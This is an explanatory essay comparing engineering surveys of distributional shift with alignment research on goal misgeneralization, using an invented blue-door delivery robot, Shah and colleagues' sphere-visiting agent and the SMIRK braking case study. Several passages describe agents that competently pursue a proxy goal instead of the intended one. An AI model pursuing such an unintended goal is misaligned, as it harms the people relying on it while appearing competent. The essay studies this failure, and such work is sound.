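# Distributional shift in dependable-systems surveys and goal misgeneralization in AI alignment

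## Distributional shift and the two kinds of failure that can follow

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system was trained on and the situations it meets in use. Such a system learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on whatever pattern it picked up. Often it makes errors, as when a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings garbles a conversation in a noisy street. Sometimes it continues to act competently but brings about something its designers never intended. Safety engineers, many of whom work on self-driving cars, have written mostly about the errors. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, focus on the competent but unintended behaviour.

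An invented example shows both kinds of failure. A company trains a delivery robot in an office building with one tenant on each floor. A lift takes the robot to the right floor, and the robot has to find the tenant's door and leave the parcel there. Every tenant's door is blue and has a name plate, which the robot's camera is sharp enough to read. Cupboards, stairwells and meeting rooms have grey doors. After some weeks the robot makes almost no mistakes. The company then runs it at night, with the corridor lights off, and later sends it to a second building, where several tenants share each floor and their doors are many colours.

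### Three ways for the data to change

In this example, the input x is the camera's picture of a door together with the name on the parcel, and the correct answer y is whether the parcel belongs at that door. The training distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each pair of input and answer in training, and the deployment distribution q(x, y) gives its frequency in use. Distributional shift means that p and q differ.

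Ordinary practice assumes that a system will meet the same distribution of cases in use as in training. Engineers hold back part of their data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part they held back. That count predicts the error rate in use only if new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because most machine-learning systems are guaranteed to perform well only if the two distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice. Suppose a company trains a robot in one building by day, and the robot succeeds on 99 percent of test trips there. The company has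 good evidence about further daytime trips in that building, but not much evidence about anything else.

A joint distribution splits into factors, and each factor can change while another stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The robot in the unlit corridor also faces covariate shift.

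Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. A model trained on X-rays collected in summer, when few patients have pneumonia, still has to be accurate in winter, when many do. The robot would face label shift in a corridor with twenty doors instead of four, if the doors otherwise looked alike, because a smaller share of the doors would be the right one.

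In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, q(x) = p(x), but the correct answers for those inputs change, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. The robot would meet concept shift if the building's management ruled that all parcels now go to the reception desk, though the corridor would look the same. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction, and an alarm that measures only how unusual the inputs are would not go off.

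How to classify the move to the second building depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole picture, including the name plate, the move is covariate shift, like the dark corridor. The correct answer for any given picture hasn't changed, but the building contains a combination that never appeared in training, a blue door with the wrong name on it. If the input is only the colour of the door, the move is much closer to concept shift, because blue used to mean "deliver here" and now often doesn't. The classification is useful, but it describes the data and isn't enough to predict how the robot will behave.

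Covariate shift has a standard remedy. Engineers can weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that the training set imitates the conditions of use. If dim corridors make up 1 percent of the training pictures and 50 percent of the pictures in use, each dim picture counts fifty times. With only a handful of dim pictures, the estimate depends heavily on which ones were collected, and with none, weighting can't help. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance becomes very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. The method also assumes that q(y|x) equals p(y|x), which they call "very strong" and "untestable", since a test would need correct answers from the new setting, which the engineers don't have. If the assumption is wrong, the system can fail without anyone noticing.

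"Semantic shift" means different things to different authors. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use it for new categories, such as selfies uploaded to a food classifier. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses it the same way, with the example of a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle category. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves "semantic" for changes in how the environment responds to actions, and *DEEDEE* (2025) follows it, with altered wind or gravity as examples. Hodge and colleagues use both senses in one review, applying the term to label and concept shift when they discuss classifiers and to changed tyre friction when they discuss agents. For the delivery robot, then, a revolving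 door might be a semantic shift in the first sense, and a freshly waxed floor in the second. The meaning of "label shift" also varies. Mohseni and colleagues use it for changed frequencies of existing answers, whereas Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with an entirely new class.

### Operational design domain, dependability and safety

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, under which its makers claim it is safe. Outside the ODD, their safety guarantees may not hold.

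Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is promised to handle, differs from the training data. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn that sign if it appears in only a few training images. Even with enough images, the model may also miss a sign because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to leave that sign unlearned. "Out of distribution" can therefore mean unlike the training data or outside the ODD, and an input can easily be one without being the other.

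If the robot's makers promise deliveries "in office buildings, at any hour", the dark corridor and the second building both fall inside the ODD. They could narrow the promise to lit corridors and enforce it with a cheap light sensor. It is harder to see how they would have excluded the second building, because they would have needed a clause about door colours and would have had no reason to write one unless they already suspected that door colours matter.

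Mohseni and colleagues distinguish the safety of a system from the dependability of a component. Safety covers the whole machine and everything its makers do to reduce the risk of hazards when parts malfunction. Dependability is a machine-learning component's ability to keep its prediction errors low in use. The robot can be safe with a poor door recogniser if it moves slowly and stops to call a porter whenever the recogniser is unsure. An excellent recogniser would not make the robot safe if its brakes were bad. In the second building, a component that reports door colours could get every colour right while the robot delivers medicine to the wrong office.

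### Policy, reward and the two failures

The robot acts as well as classifying, and it learned how to act through reinforcement learning. A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A reward is a number that the training set-up returns after an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The company's robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers to the right tenant's door and 0 otherwise.

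That reward is sound, because a delivery to the wrong person never earns anything. But in the training building, the intended goal, "go to the door with the name on the parcel", earns the same total as a proxy goal, "go to the blue door". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two versions of a model can both score well in training and still differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. Colour is plausibly easier to extract from a picture than a printed name, so suppose the robot ends up with the blue-door rule.

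*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally defines capability misgeneralization as a policy acting incompetently outside its training distribution. The delivery robot fails this way at night, when it can't find doors, stops in front of a radiator and comes back with its parcels. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently advances a goal other than the intended one. The robot fails this way by day in the second building, where it leaves the lift, steers round the people in the corridor and delivers a law firm's parcel to a dentist's blue door.

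Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single real agent. It moved through a simulated landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres, earning reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order and losing reward for a wrong visit. The order varied from episode to episode, but during training a partner bot always took the correct route, so the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. The agent could observe its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. It scored much worse than an agent moving randomly or not at all, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. The researchers attribute a goal to the agent because its behaviour fits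 one, and their definition does not require an inner representation of the goal or a "desire" to reach it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this failure might be the more dangerous of the two, since an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that loses its capabilities only causes accidents. Accidents can still be serious, though. An incompetent car at motorway speed can kill people, so engineers have good reason to worry about incompetence. The argument is better read as one about how the danger grows with skill, and Ngo and colleagues describe a mechanism for this. Take an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model should reduce its mistakes in carrying out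 plans, but if the reward estimate is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, headlights and a better map would fix the delivery robot's trouble at night, but they would also help it deliver parcels to the wrong blue doors sooner.

The size of the shift is also a poor guide to the harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, there is no general rule that risk rises steadily with distance from the training distribution. Measured in pixels, the dark corridor is probably further from the training pictures than the second building is, but in the corridor the robot merely comes back with its parcels.

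### Where the two literatures come from

The engineering surveys grew out of functional-safety standards. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic control systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both require hazard analysis, a documented design, and verification of each component and then of the whole system. They deal chiefly with broken parts and software mistakes, but a learned component can misread a scene even when neither is present. ISO 21448, a later standard for road vehicles, addresses such hazards, which come from the limits of a function that is working as built. The standards still do not fully suit machine learning. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40 percent of the software safety methods they reviewed do not apply to machine-learning models.

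In AI alignment, much of the discussion goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for practical engineering approaches. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong: the designers may have written down the wrong objective, they may have the right objective but find it impractical to check often, or they may have the right objective but inadequate training data or an inadequate model. Distributional shift belongs to the last group. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes it in a similar list of safety problems and credits the idea to machine-learning work from 2009.

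Amodei and colleagues also imagined a cleaning robot that uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors, or washes a pet with soap the first time it encounters one. They wanted such a system to perform well often in a new setting, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A safety engineer could adopt both aims unchanged, and engineering surveys do cite their paper.

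The blue-door robot fits their category, a correct objective with poor training data. But their discussion is mostly about systems that overconfidently misjudge their surroundings, and the robot sees the doors in the second building correctly. Langosco and colleagues made cases like this a separate category. They first called it "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

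## How engineering surveys classify distributional shift

Engineering surveys mostly classify distributional shift by its effect on how often a learned component makes mistakes. Two of them show how close this approach comes to covering the blue-door robot. In 2021, Mohseni and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin published a survey of about 300 papers, which they revised in 2022. In October 2025, Hodge and colleagues at the University of York published a narrower survey on detecting unfamiliar inputs and how engineers can use detection at each stage of a system's development.

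### Three kinds of error and three strategies

Mohseni and colleagues looked for safety properties addressed in both AI safety papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and software safety standards. Their survey covers only the design of learning algorithms and the dependability of components, not the hardware that runs the algorithms or the safety of the whole machine.

They divide prediction errors into three types. Generalization error is the probability that a model h gives a wrong answer on a new case from the training distribution p:

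R_p(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from p.

Engineers can't calculate R_p(h), the probability that a model h makes an error on a case from distribution p, exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it from cases held back from training. Distributional error is the increase in that probability when the cases come from a different distribution q, or R_q(h) − R_p(h). Adversarial error comes from small, deliberate changes to an input, such as an alteration of pixels that no person would notice but that makes a network misread the picture. Mohseni and colleagues class the attacker as a security threat rather than a design limitation, but they also review the defences.

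Suppose the delivery robot misjudges 1 percent of doors in the training building by day. In the dark corridor it misjudges 31 percent because it can't make the doors out. In the second building it also misjudges 31 percent, because it accepts blue doors with the wrong name and rejects the right doors in other colours. The distributional error is 30 percentage points in both places, but in the dark corridor the robot comes back with its parcels, while in the second building it leaves them with strangers. The definition is sound, but it measures only how often a component errs, not whether those errors amount to competent pursuit of a different goal.

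Mohseni and colleagues trace distributional error to covariate shift, label shift, and inputs that share no meaning with the training data, such as a character from another alphabet given to a model that reads handwritten English. They want the model to abstain on inputs of this last kind. Their list omits concept shift, in which the correct answers change, but Hodge and colleagues include it.

Most of the image test sets that the surveys describe for covariate shift are variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One variant has corrupted images, another has artistic renditions, and a third has new photographs collected by the original procedure. Even the best classifiers were highly sensitive to small details of how this third set was made. Every picture in these sets has a correct label, so researchers can measure how often a model errs and on which kinds of pictures.

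The survey sorts the remedies into three strategies. One is inherently safe design, which means building a model that engineers can prove is free of errors in its intended domain. Mohseni and colleagues concede that this is an open problem. Proving a network correct is NP-hard, so the computing time can rise steeply as the network grows, and one method they cite as scalable handles up to 10,000 nodes. Many researchers therefore turn to simulation, searching for situations in which the system fails.

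The most common strategy is to improve performance and robustness, for instance with larger networks, more varied training data, or training that penalises a model for changing its answer when a picture changes slightly. However, the survey cites Li and colleagues, who found that the training methods that work best against one distributional shift may even do harm under another.

Run-time error detection starts from the assumption that some errors will remain. The model gives an output only when its confidence is high and otherwise triggers a fail-safe plan, so it makes fewer errors but also handles fewer cases. This wouldn't help much with a robot that is confident about blue doors, because high confidence doesn't trigger the fail-safe plan.

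However, one robustness technique, domain randomization, could have fixed the blue-door robot. Engineers using it randomly vary the training inputs so that the model will also work in settings it was not trained on. Random door colours would have left the name plate as the only reliable cue. But an engineer worried about prediction errors in bad light would more likely vary the brightness, which would make the robot better at finding blue doors.

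### "What the model actually learned"

Mohseni and colleagues come closest to discussing goals in a passage on design specification. Safety engineers normally write down what software must do and then review the software against that document. A learned component has no equivalent document because it learns its task from examples. They write that this could lead to a mismatch between "designer objectives" and "what the model actually learned", and hence to unintended functionality. This description fits the blue-door robot well.

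The surveys offer several remedies. Engineers can specify the training data and check its coverage, which partly substitutes for specifying the behaviour. They can also break a learned component into smaller ones with smaller tasks. For agents, they can add terms to the training objective to enforce safety, or use simulated environments to specify and verify the agent's training goals.

Smaller tasks would help the delivery robot a lot. The other remedies depend on someone already suspecting that the colour of the doors matters. A penalty for collisions doesn't affect which door the robot picks. Covering all the corridors, furniture and hours of the day still leaves every tenant's door blue. A simulation that copies the training building has blue doors too, so the robot would pass every test in it. For simulated environments, the survey cites OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of ready-made reinforcement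 learning tasks. A high score in such a task is evidence that the policy earns the reward, but a policy that pursues the proxy goal would earn it too.

An earlier version of the passage appears in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In it, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues described the mismatch in nearly the same words, but without the advice on agents. Their table of techniques lists two alignment papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, under design specification, which is part of inherently safe design, the one strategy they decided not to pursue. They wrote that inherently safe AI was still far off, so they would concentrate on safe failure and safety margins.

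The later survey reviews inherently safe design, but its table lists neither paper. In that survey, design specification means formal rules for a model, such as a rule that a classifier's answer should stay the same under twelve kinds of image distortion. A company with test cars on the road can immediately use properties that can be checked mechanically, so the choice seems to reflect practical priorities more than neglect.

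The survey's vocabulary fits this. The word "reward" does not appear in its main text. "Goal" usually refers to researchers' aims, such as reducing generalization error, which the survey calls the first goal of machine learning. It refers to a learned system's goals only in the phrase about an agent's training goals. Outside the passage on designers, "objective" mostly means a mathematical function to optimise or the purpose of the survey.

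The survey also covers a way to examine what a model has learned, though Mohseni and colleagues don't connect it with goals. Bojarski and colleagues built VisualBackProp, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. They applied it to a network that controls a steering wheel and found that the network responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. On the delivery robot, such a tool might well have highlighted the blue paint and not the name plate, which would have warned the robot's makers. Mohseni and colleagues are cautious about relying on such explanations. Nobody has proved that they are complete, and designers mainly use them to improve networks, not to support safety assessments.

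### The world, the design domain and the model

Unlike Mohseni and colleagues, who classify errors, Hodge and colleagues classify situations. They draw everything a system could meet as a region W, for the world. Inside W is C, the operational design domain, and inside C is M, the part that the trained model covers. Since the model only approximates the domain, some of C falls outside M. They shade this part grey and attribute it to missing or faulty data. M also has holes, labelled B, which they attribute to the model's structure or training.

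The traffic signs from the previous section illustrate these regions. The Chinese sign lies outside C, the rare European sign lies in the grey area, and the sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings lies in a hole. For a car that can drive anywhere without human help, C is as large as W.

The diagram helps an engineer decide what to repair. If a failure lies outside C, the makers can keep the system away from such situations or widen their promise. A failure in the grey area needs more data, and one in a hole needs different training. A blue door with the wrong name lies inside C, because the robot's makers promised deliveries in office buildings, and in the grey area, because the training data contained no such door. An engineer using the diagram would therefore collect pictures of similar doors, which is a sound response. But the diagram does not distinguish a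 robot that halts at this door from one that leaves the parcel there.

For agents, Hodge and colleagues adopt the distinction between sensory and semantic shifts from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe an agent's task as ⟨S, A, P, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the reward function. A semantic shift changes P. A sensory shift changes what the agent observes but not P, as when an agent trained in daylight operates at night.

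Neither category involves R. In the second building, the floor and the lift respond to the robot as they did before, so the move counts as a sensory shift, like the dark corridor. The reward rule hasn't changed either, since a delivery to the right tenant still earns 1. The connection between blue doors and reward has changed, and the classification has no name for that. The body of the review uses the word "reward" only in the standard definition of reinforcement learning.

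They suggest that a monitor could detect a semantic shift by comparing the agent's observed behaviour with its learned behaviour. A robot that heads for a blue door is doing what it learned to do, so this comparison would presumably raise no alarm.

### When a robot's function changes

The York review has a category that sounds as if it might fit the blue-door robot. In an "agent-centric shift", the system's function changes while its surroundings stay the same. In the review's example, a robot that cleans a hospital will encounter a different distribution from one that delivers medical supplies there. The review lists this as a cause of semantic shift, in the sense of a gap in the system's knowledge.

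In Hodge and colleagues' example, the people who run the hospital knowingly change the robot's job. In goal misgeneralization, the job stays the same, but the robot has been working towards something else since training. Hodge and colleagues are interested in the change of function because it brings new data, and they don't discuss whether the robot takes up its new job or competently carries on with the old one.

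They come closer with what they call a "semantic gap" between the functionality that people intend and what they specify. Developers often begin with high-level goals, which are hard to turn into a complete and correct specification. The delivery robot shows why this gap differs from the one that Mohseni and colleagues describe. Its reward correctly specified what the company intended, but the robot learned something else. Hodge and colleagues do say that a situation inside the design domain may be unsafe because of "incomplete learning by the ML model". This is close, but the blue-door robot learned a complete rule that was wrong.

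Their remarks on relevance also apply to goals. A ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under black ones, but many neural networks become highly uncertain there. An ideal detector, they argue, would ignore features that don't matter to the task. But someone has to decide which features matter. The delivery company would choose the plate on the door. If engineers instead infer relevance from the trained network, as some of the methods in the review do, they may conclude that the colour is what matters.

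Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe", and they point out that a system can handle something unfamiliar well. So they would hardly claim that the absence of an alarm proves the robot is delivering to the right people. However, they are cautious about detection because of gaps in the data and the specification, and they do not work through the case of a competent system with the wrong goal.

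### How far the pattern extends

Some of this is excusable given the dates. Mohseni and colleagues finished their revision in March 2022, and Shah and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization* that October. Langosco and colleagues had described the phenomenon in 2021, but under an earlier name, so a survey of engineering practice could easily have missed it. The York review came out three years after the term did, and its 162 references include neither a paper on goal misgeneralization nor *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though this is partly excusable because its subject is narrower.

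*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) lists robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety as four research problems at the same level, a classification that can include both the dependable-systems and alignment literatures. Mohseni and colleagues summarised that list in a sentence but chose a different classification because their subject was components.

Hodge and colleagues draw on two further surveys. They take from Houben and colleagues the point that no realistic set of training data can capture every scenario, and from Tambon and colleagues the point that neural networks lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification needs. Those surveys may well contain more about goals than these two points suggest.

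### The modular defence

Engineering surveys can reasonably leave out goals when perception is the only learned part of a system. Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sensors record the surroundings, perception turns the recordings into objects and concepts, planning chooses a course of action, and controllers carry it out. If people write the planner, the system's goal is in code that engineers can read, test and correct. The perception component has no goal, and any shortcut it learned will show up as a wrong label, which dependability research already covers.

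This would work for the delivery robot. Its learned component would read the name on each plate, and a hand-written rule would compare that name with the one on the parcel, so the colour of the door would not affect the decision. Mohseni and colleagues similarly advise splitting components into smaller tasks. They also recommend a modular approach by Dreossi and colleagues, which lets engineers apply formal methods to a large system even if its perception has no precise specification.

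The defence depends on how engineers divide the work between perception and planning. If the learned component outputs "this is the recipient's door" instead of the text on the plate, it can learn the blue-door rule, and the hand-written planner will send the robot to the dentist with the parcel. Engineers would correctly record this as a misclassification, but the misclassifications would all lead the robot to blue doors.

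It also depends on people continuing to write the planner, an assumption that was doubtful from the start. In 2020, Mohseni and colleagues named motion planning alongside perception as a task for which autonomous vehicles rely on machine learning. They listed PilotNet as an example of a perception unit, although it turns camera images directly into steering commands. Even though PilotNet did the steering itself, they had still monitored it by estimating the error of each output, using a second network that learns to predict how large the error will be on a given image.

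Learned planning was an ordinary part of the subject by the time of the York review. Hodge and colleagues place machine learning in both the perception and planning stages of their model system. They cite a 2024 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a car's driving policy while a person supervises and intervenes. They also cite a 2025 planner that learns from human driving and generates paths for all the vehicles in a scene. Tesla has put a design of this kind on public roads, describing version 12 of its driver-assistance software, released in 2024, as a single end-to-end network that replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets.

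Suppose a car's network learns from recordings of human drivers. At most junctions, cars in neighbouring lanes get a green light together, so "go when the light is green" and "go when the next car goes" lead to nearly the same driving. They lead to different driving where the neighbouring lane has its own arrow signal. A car that had learned the second rule would pull away smoothly on red when the next car left on its arrow, even if its cameras had detected the red light correctly. An engineer could look up the rule for red lights in a modular car's planner, but an end-to-end car has no written rule to check. This invented case doesn't show that any car on the road has learned such a rule, only that the modular defence can't exclude it.

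Engineers can still put a separate safeguard around a learned planner. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Musau and colleagues that adds hand-over logic to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The logic calculates which states the vehicle could reach in the next moments and passes control to a safety controller if any of them looks unsafe. Because this doesn't depend on knowing the learned controller's goal, it addresses goal misgeneralization better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs does. At the junction, the safety controller could brake for a crossing lorry whatever rule the network had learned.

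The safeguard needs a definition of "unsafe" that people can write down in advance, which they largely can for collisions. But to prevent wrong deliveries, the delivery robot's safeguard would have to read the name plate and compare it with the parcel, which is the task the robot was supposed to learn.

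## A pedestrian braking system and its detector of unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that keeps its goal in hand-written code and uses machine learning only to recognise pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough for a stated use. The team also released the code and 185 gigabytes of data, so outsiders can follow the engineering method from the first hazard to the last test and find a few things in the results that the team did not discuss.

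### From hazards to data

The team identified two hazards in a workshop. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian and fails to brake, which could easily kill someone, although the driver can still brake. In the second, which the team calls ghost braking, SMIRK brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and this one requirement covers both hazards. The team derived two further requirements from it. The learned component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds (the "if"), and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if"). The team therefore added the detector of unfamiliar inputs to address ghost braking.

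The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead, and meets no traffic and at most one pedestrian. For the training and test images, the team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance from the car. They added 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road.

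They then divided the data by figure. The network trained on two men, a woman and the cylinder. The developers tested it on another man, another woman, the sphere and the cone. Engineers not involved in developing the network verified it separately on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. All the test figures were new to the network, which makes the tests a mild case of covariate shift.

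Borg and colleagues found that the network needed pictures of cylinders to learn to tell pedestrians from other objects, though these pictures made up only 0.23 percent of the development data. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone scripts it, so without the cylinders, "find the pedestrian" and "find the object on the road" would have fitted the training pictures equally well. A network trained without cylinders might have learned a shortcut much like the robot's blue-door rule, though a test with a cone could have exposed it.

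### How the check works

When the radar predicts a collision, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a standard network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. If it draws one, a second network examines the contents of the box. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

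The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version compresses the picture by about 97 percent, to 1,024 numbers. It learned from the training pictures, so it should rebuild similar pictures well and others badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared error between the pixels of the original and rebuilt pictures exceeds 0.004. The team chose a threshold that rejected roughly as many validation samples as there were known outliers among them. This is practical, but it makes the threshold depend on the number of outliers in one artificial data set.

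At first they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This approach looked promising for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone altered too little of the image to affect the reconstruction error much. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object, and stretching the contents of the bounding box to a pedestrian's average proportions worked best. The final version therefore checks whether the object is unfamiliar and ignores most of the scene.

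The autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up training images. They turned off the check for objects less than 10 metres away. If the check rejects an object even once beyond that distance, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in all later frames.

SMIRK does not brake when its check for unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm. The check can cancel a YOLOv5 detection, but it can't find a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed. This protects against ghost braking, but if the check wrongly rejects a real person, SMIRK won't brake for them.

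### What the tests found

The independent verification gave these results with and without the autoencoder check:

| Requirement | Limit | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

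SMIRK failed the requirement on false positives without the check, which cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. None of the remaining ones was a cube or pyramid, and most were distant children. Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is less than half of the area they cover together, so a real child with a badly drawn box is a false positive, even though braking would be right.

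The check also raised the number of misses in the verification from 210 to 2,972. In the developers' own tests, it had removed 431 false positives and added only 20 misses. Of the 2,762 additional misses in the verification, 2,546 were pictures of the construction worker, the only adult man in that data set, while 203 were of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. No construction worker appeared in training, and his clothes were plausibly hard for the autoencoder to reconstruct. If so, the check worked as designed by rejecting someone who looked unlike the training data, but it rejected a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 had recognised almost every time. The team included distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the trouble at close range in its log of erroneous behaviour, but not the misses of the construction worker.

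The last row of the table does not match the written requirement, which is that in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. The reported test allows 3 percent of sequences to break this rule instead of 1 percent. SMIRK breaks it in 2.3 percent of sequences, so it passes the test but would fail the written requirement.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 further scenarios with shapes, SMIRK never braked. It passed again when the team randomly varied the numerical settings by up to 10 percent. These results are good evidence that the parts work together, but 25 scenarios are too few to show how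 often the check would reject a construction worker at a critical moment.

### The safety argument and later work

The team used AMLAS, a University of York procedure with six stages and 34 prescribed documents, to turn these results into an argument. The top claim is that the pedestrian recogniser meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch supports this claim with evidence about how the team developed the component, and another with evidence about how it behaves in the complete system. The team also recorded in the argument its assumption that the earlier hazard analysis allocated the right requirements to the component.

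Borg and colleagues conclude that the component is safe for its design domain, but warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They acknowledge that the simulator offers very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. They also gave every human figure the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, which could have affected the system tests.

SMIRK is best read as an early worked example, because ISO 21448 was still a draft when the team used it and detection methods have since become more varied. In newer work reviewed by Hodge and colleagues, Cultrera and colleagues (2023) use an autoencoder to rebuild a map of an image classifier's attention instead of the image itself, and Greer and Trivedi (2024) use a model trained on pictures and text to find driving scenes unlike those in a data set. FORTRESS, a 2025 system for mobile robots, generates fallback plans while the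 robot is running, whereas SMIRK has only one fallback. However, the York review found only limited work on verifying detectors for safety-critical use.

### Five common scores

SMIRK's reconstruction error is one of several common ways to score an input. Each raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, but they measure different things.

**Highest class probability.** A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

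p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if the largest p_k is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier has three classes, pedestrian, cyclist and cone. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so there is no alarm. Raw scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which would trigger one. Given a picture of a horse, the classifier still has to divide the probability among these three classes, because it has no others.

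**Entropy.** This score uses all the probabilities and rises as they spread out:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and ln K if K classes share it equally. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest value, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

**Disagreement in an ensemble.** Engineers train M networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and average their probabilities to get p̄. The entropy of the average has two parts:

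H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + D

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and D is their disagreement. If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0.06, so D is about 0.64. If both give 0.5, the average is again 0.5, but D is 0. Researchers call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred figure. They call D epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to decide between possible models.

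**Reconstruction error.** For a picture x with n pixel values and its rebuilt version x′, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, SMIRK's threshold of 0.004 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percent of the full range, because the square root of 0.004 is about 0.063.

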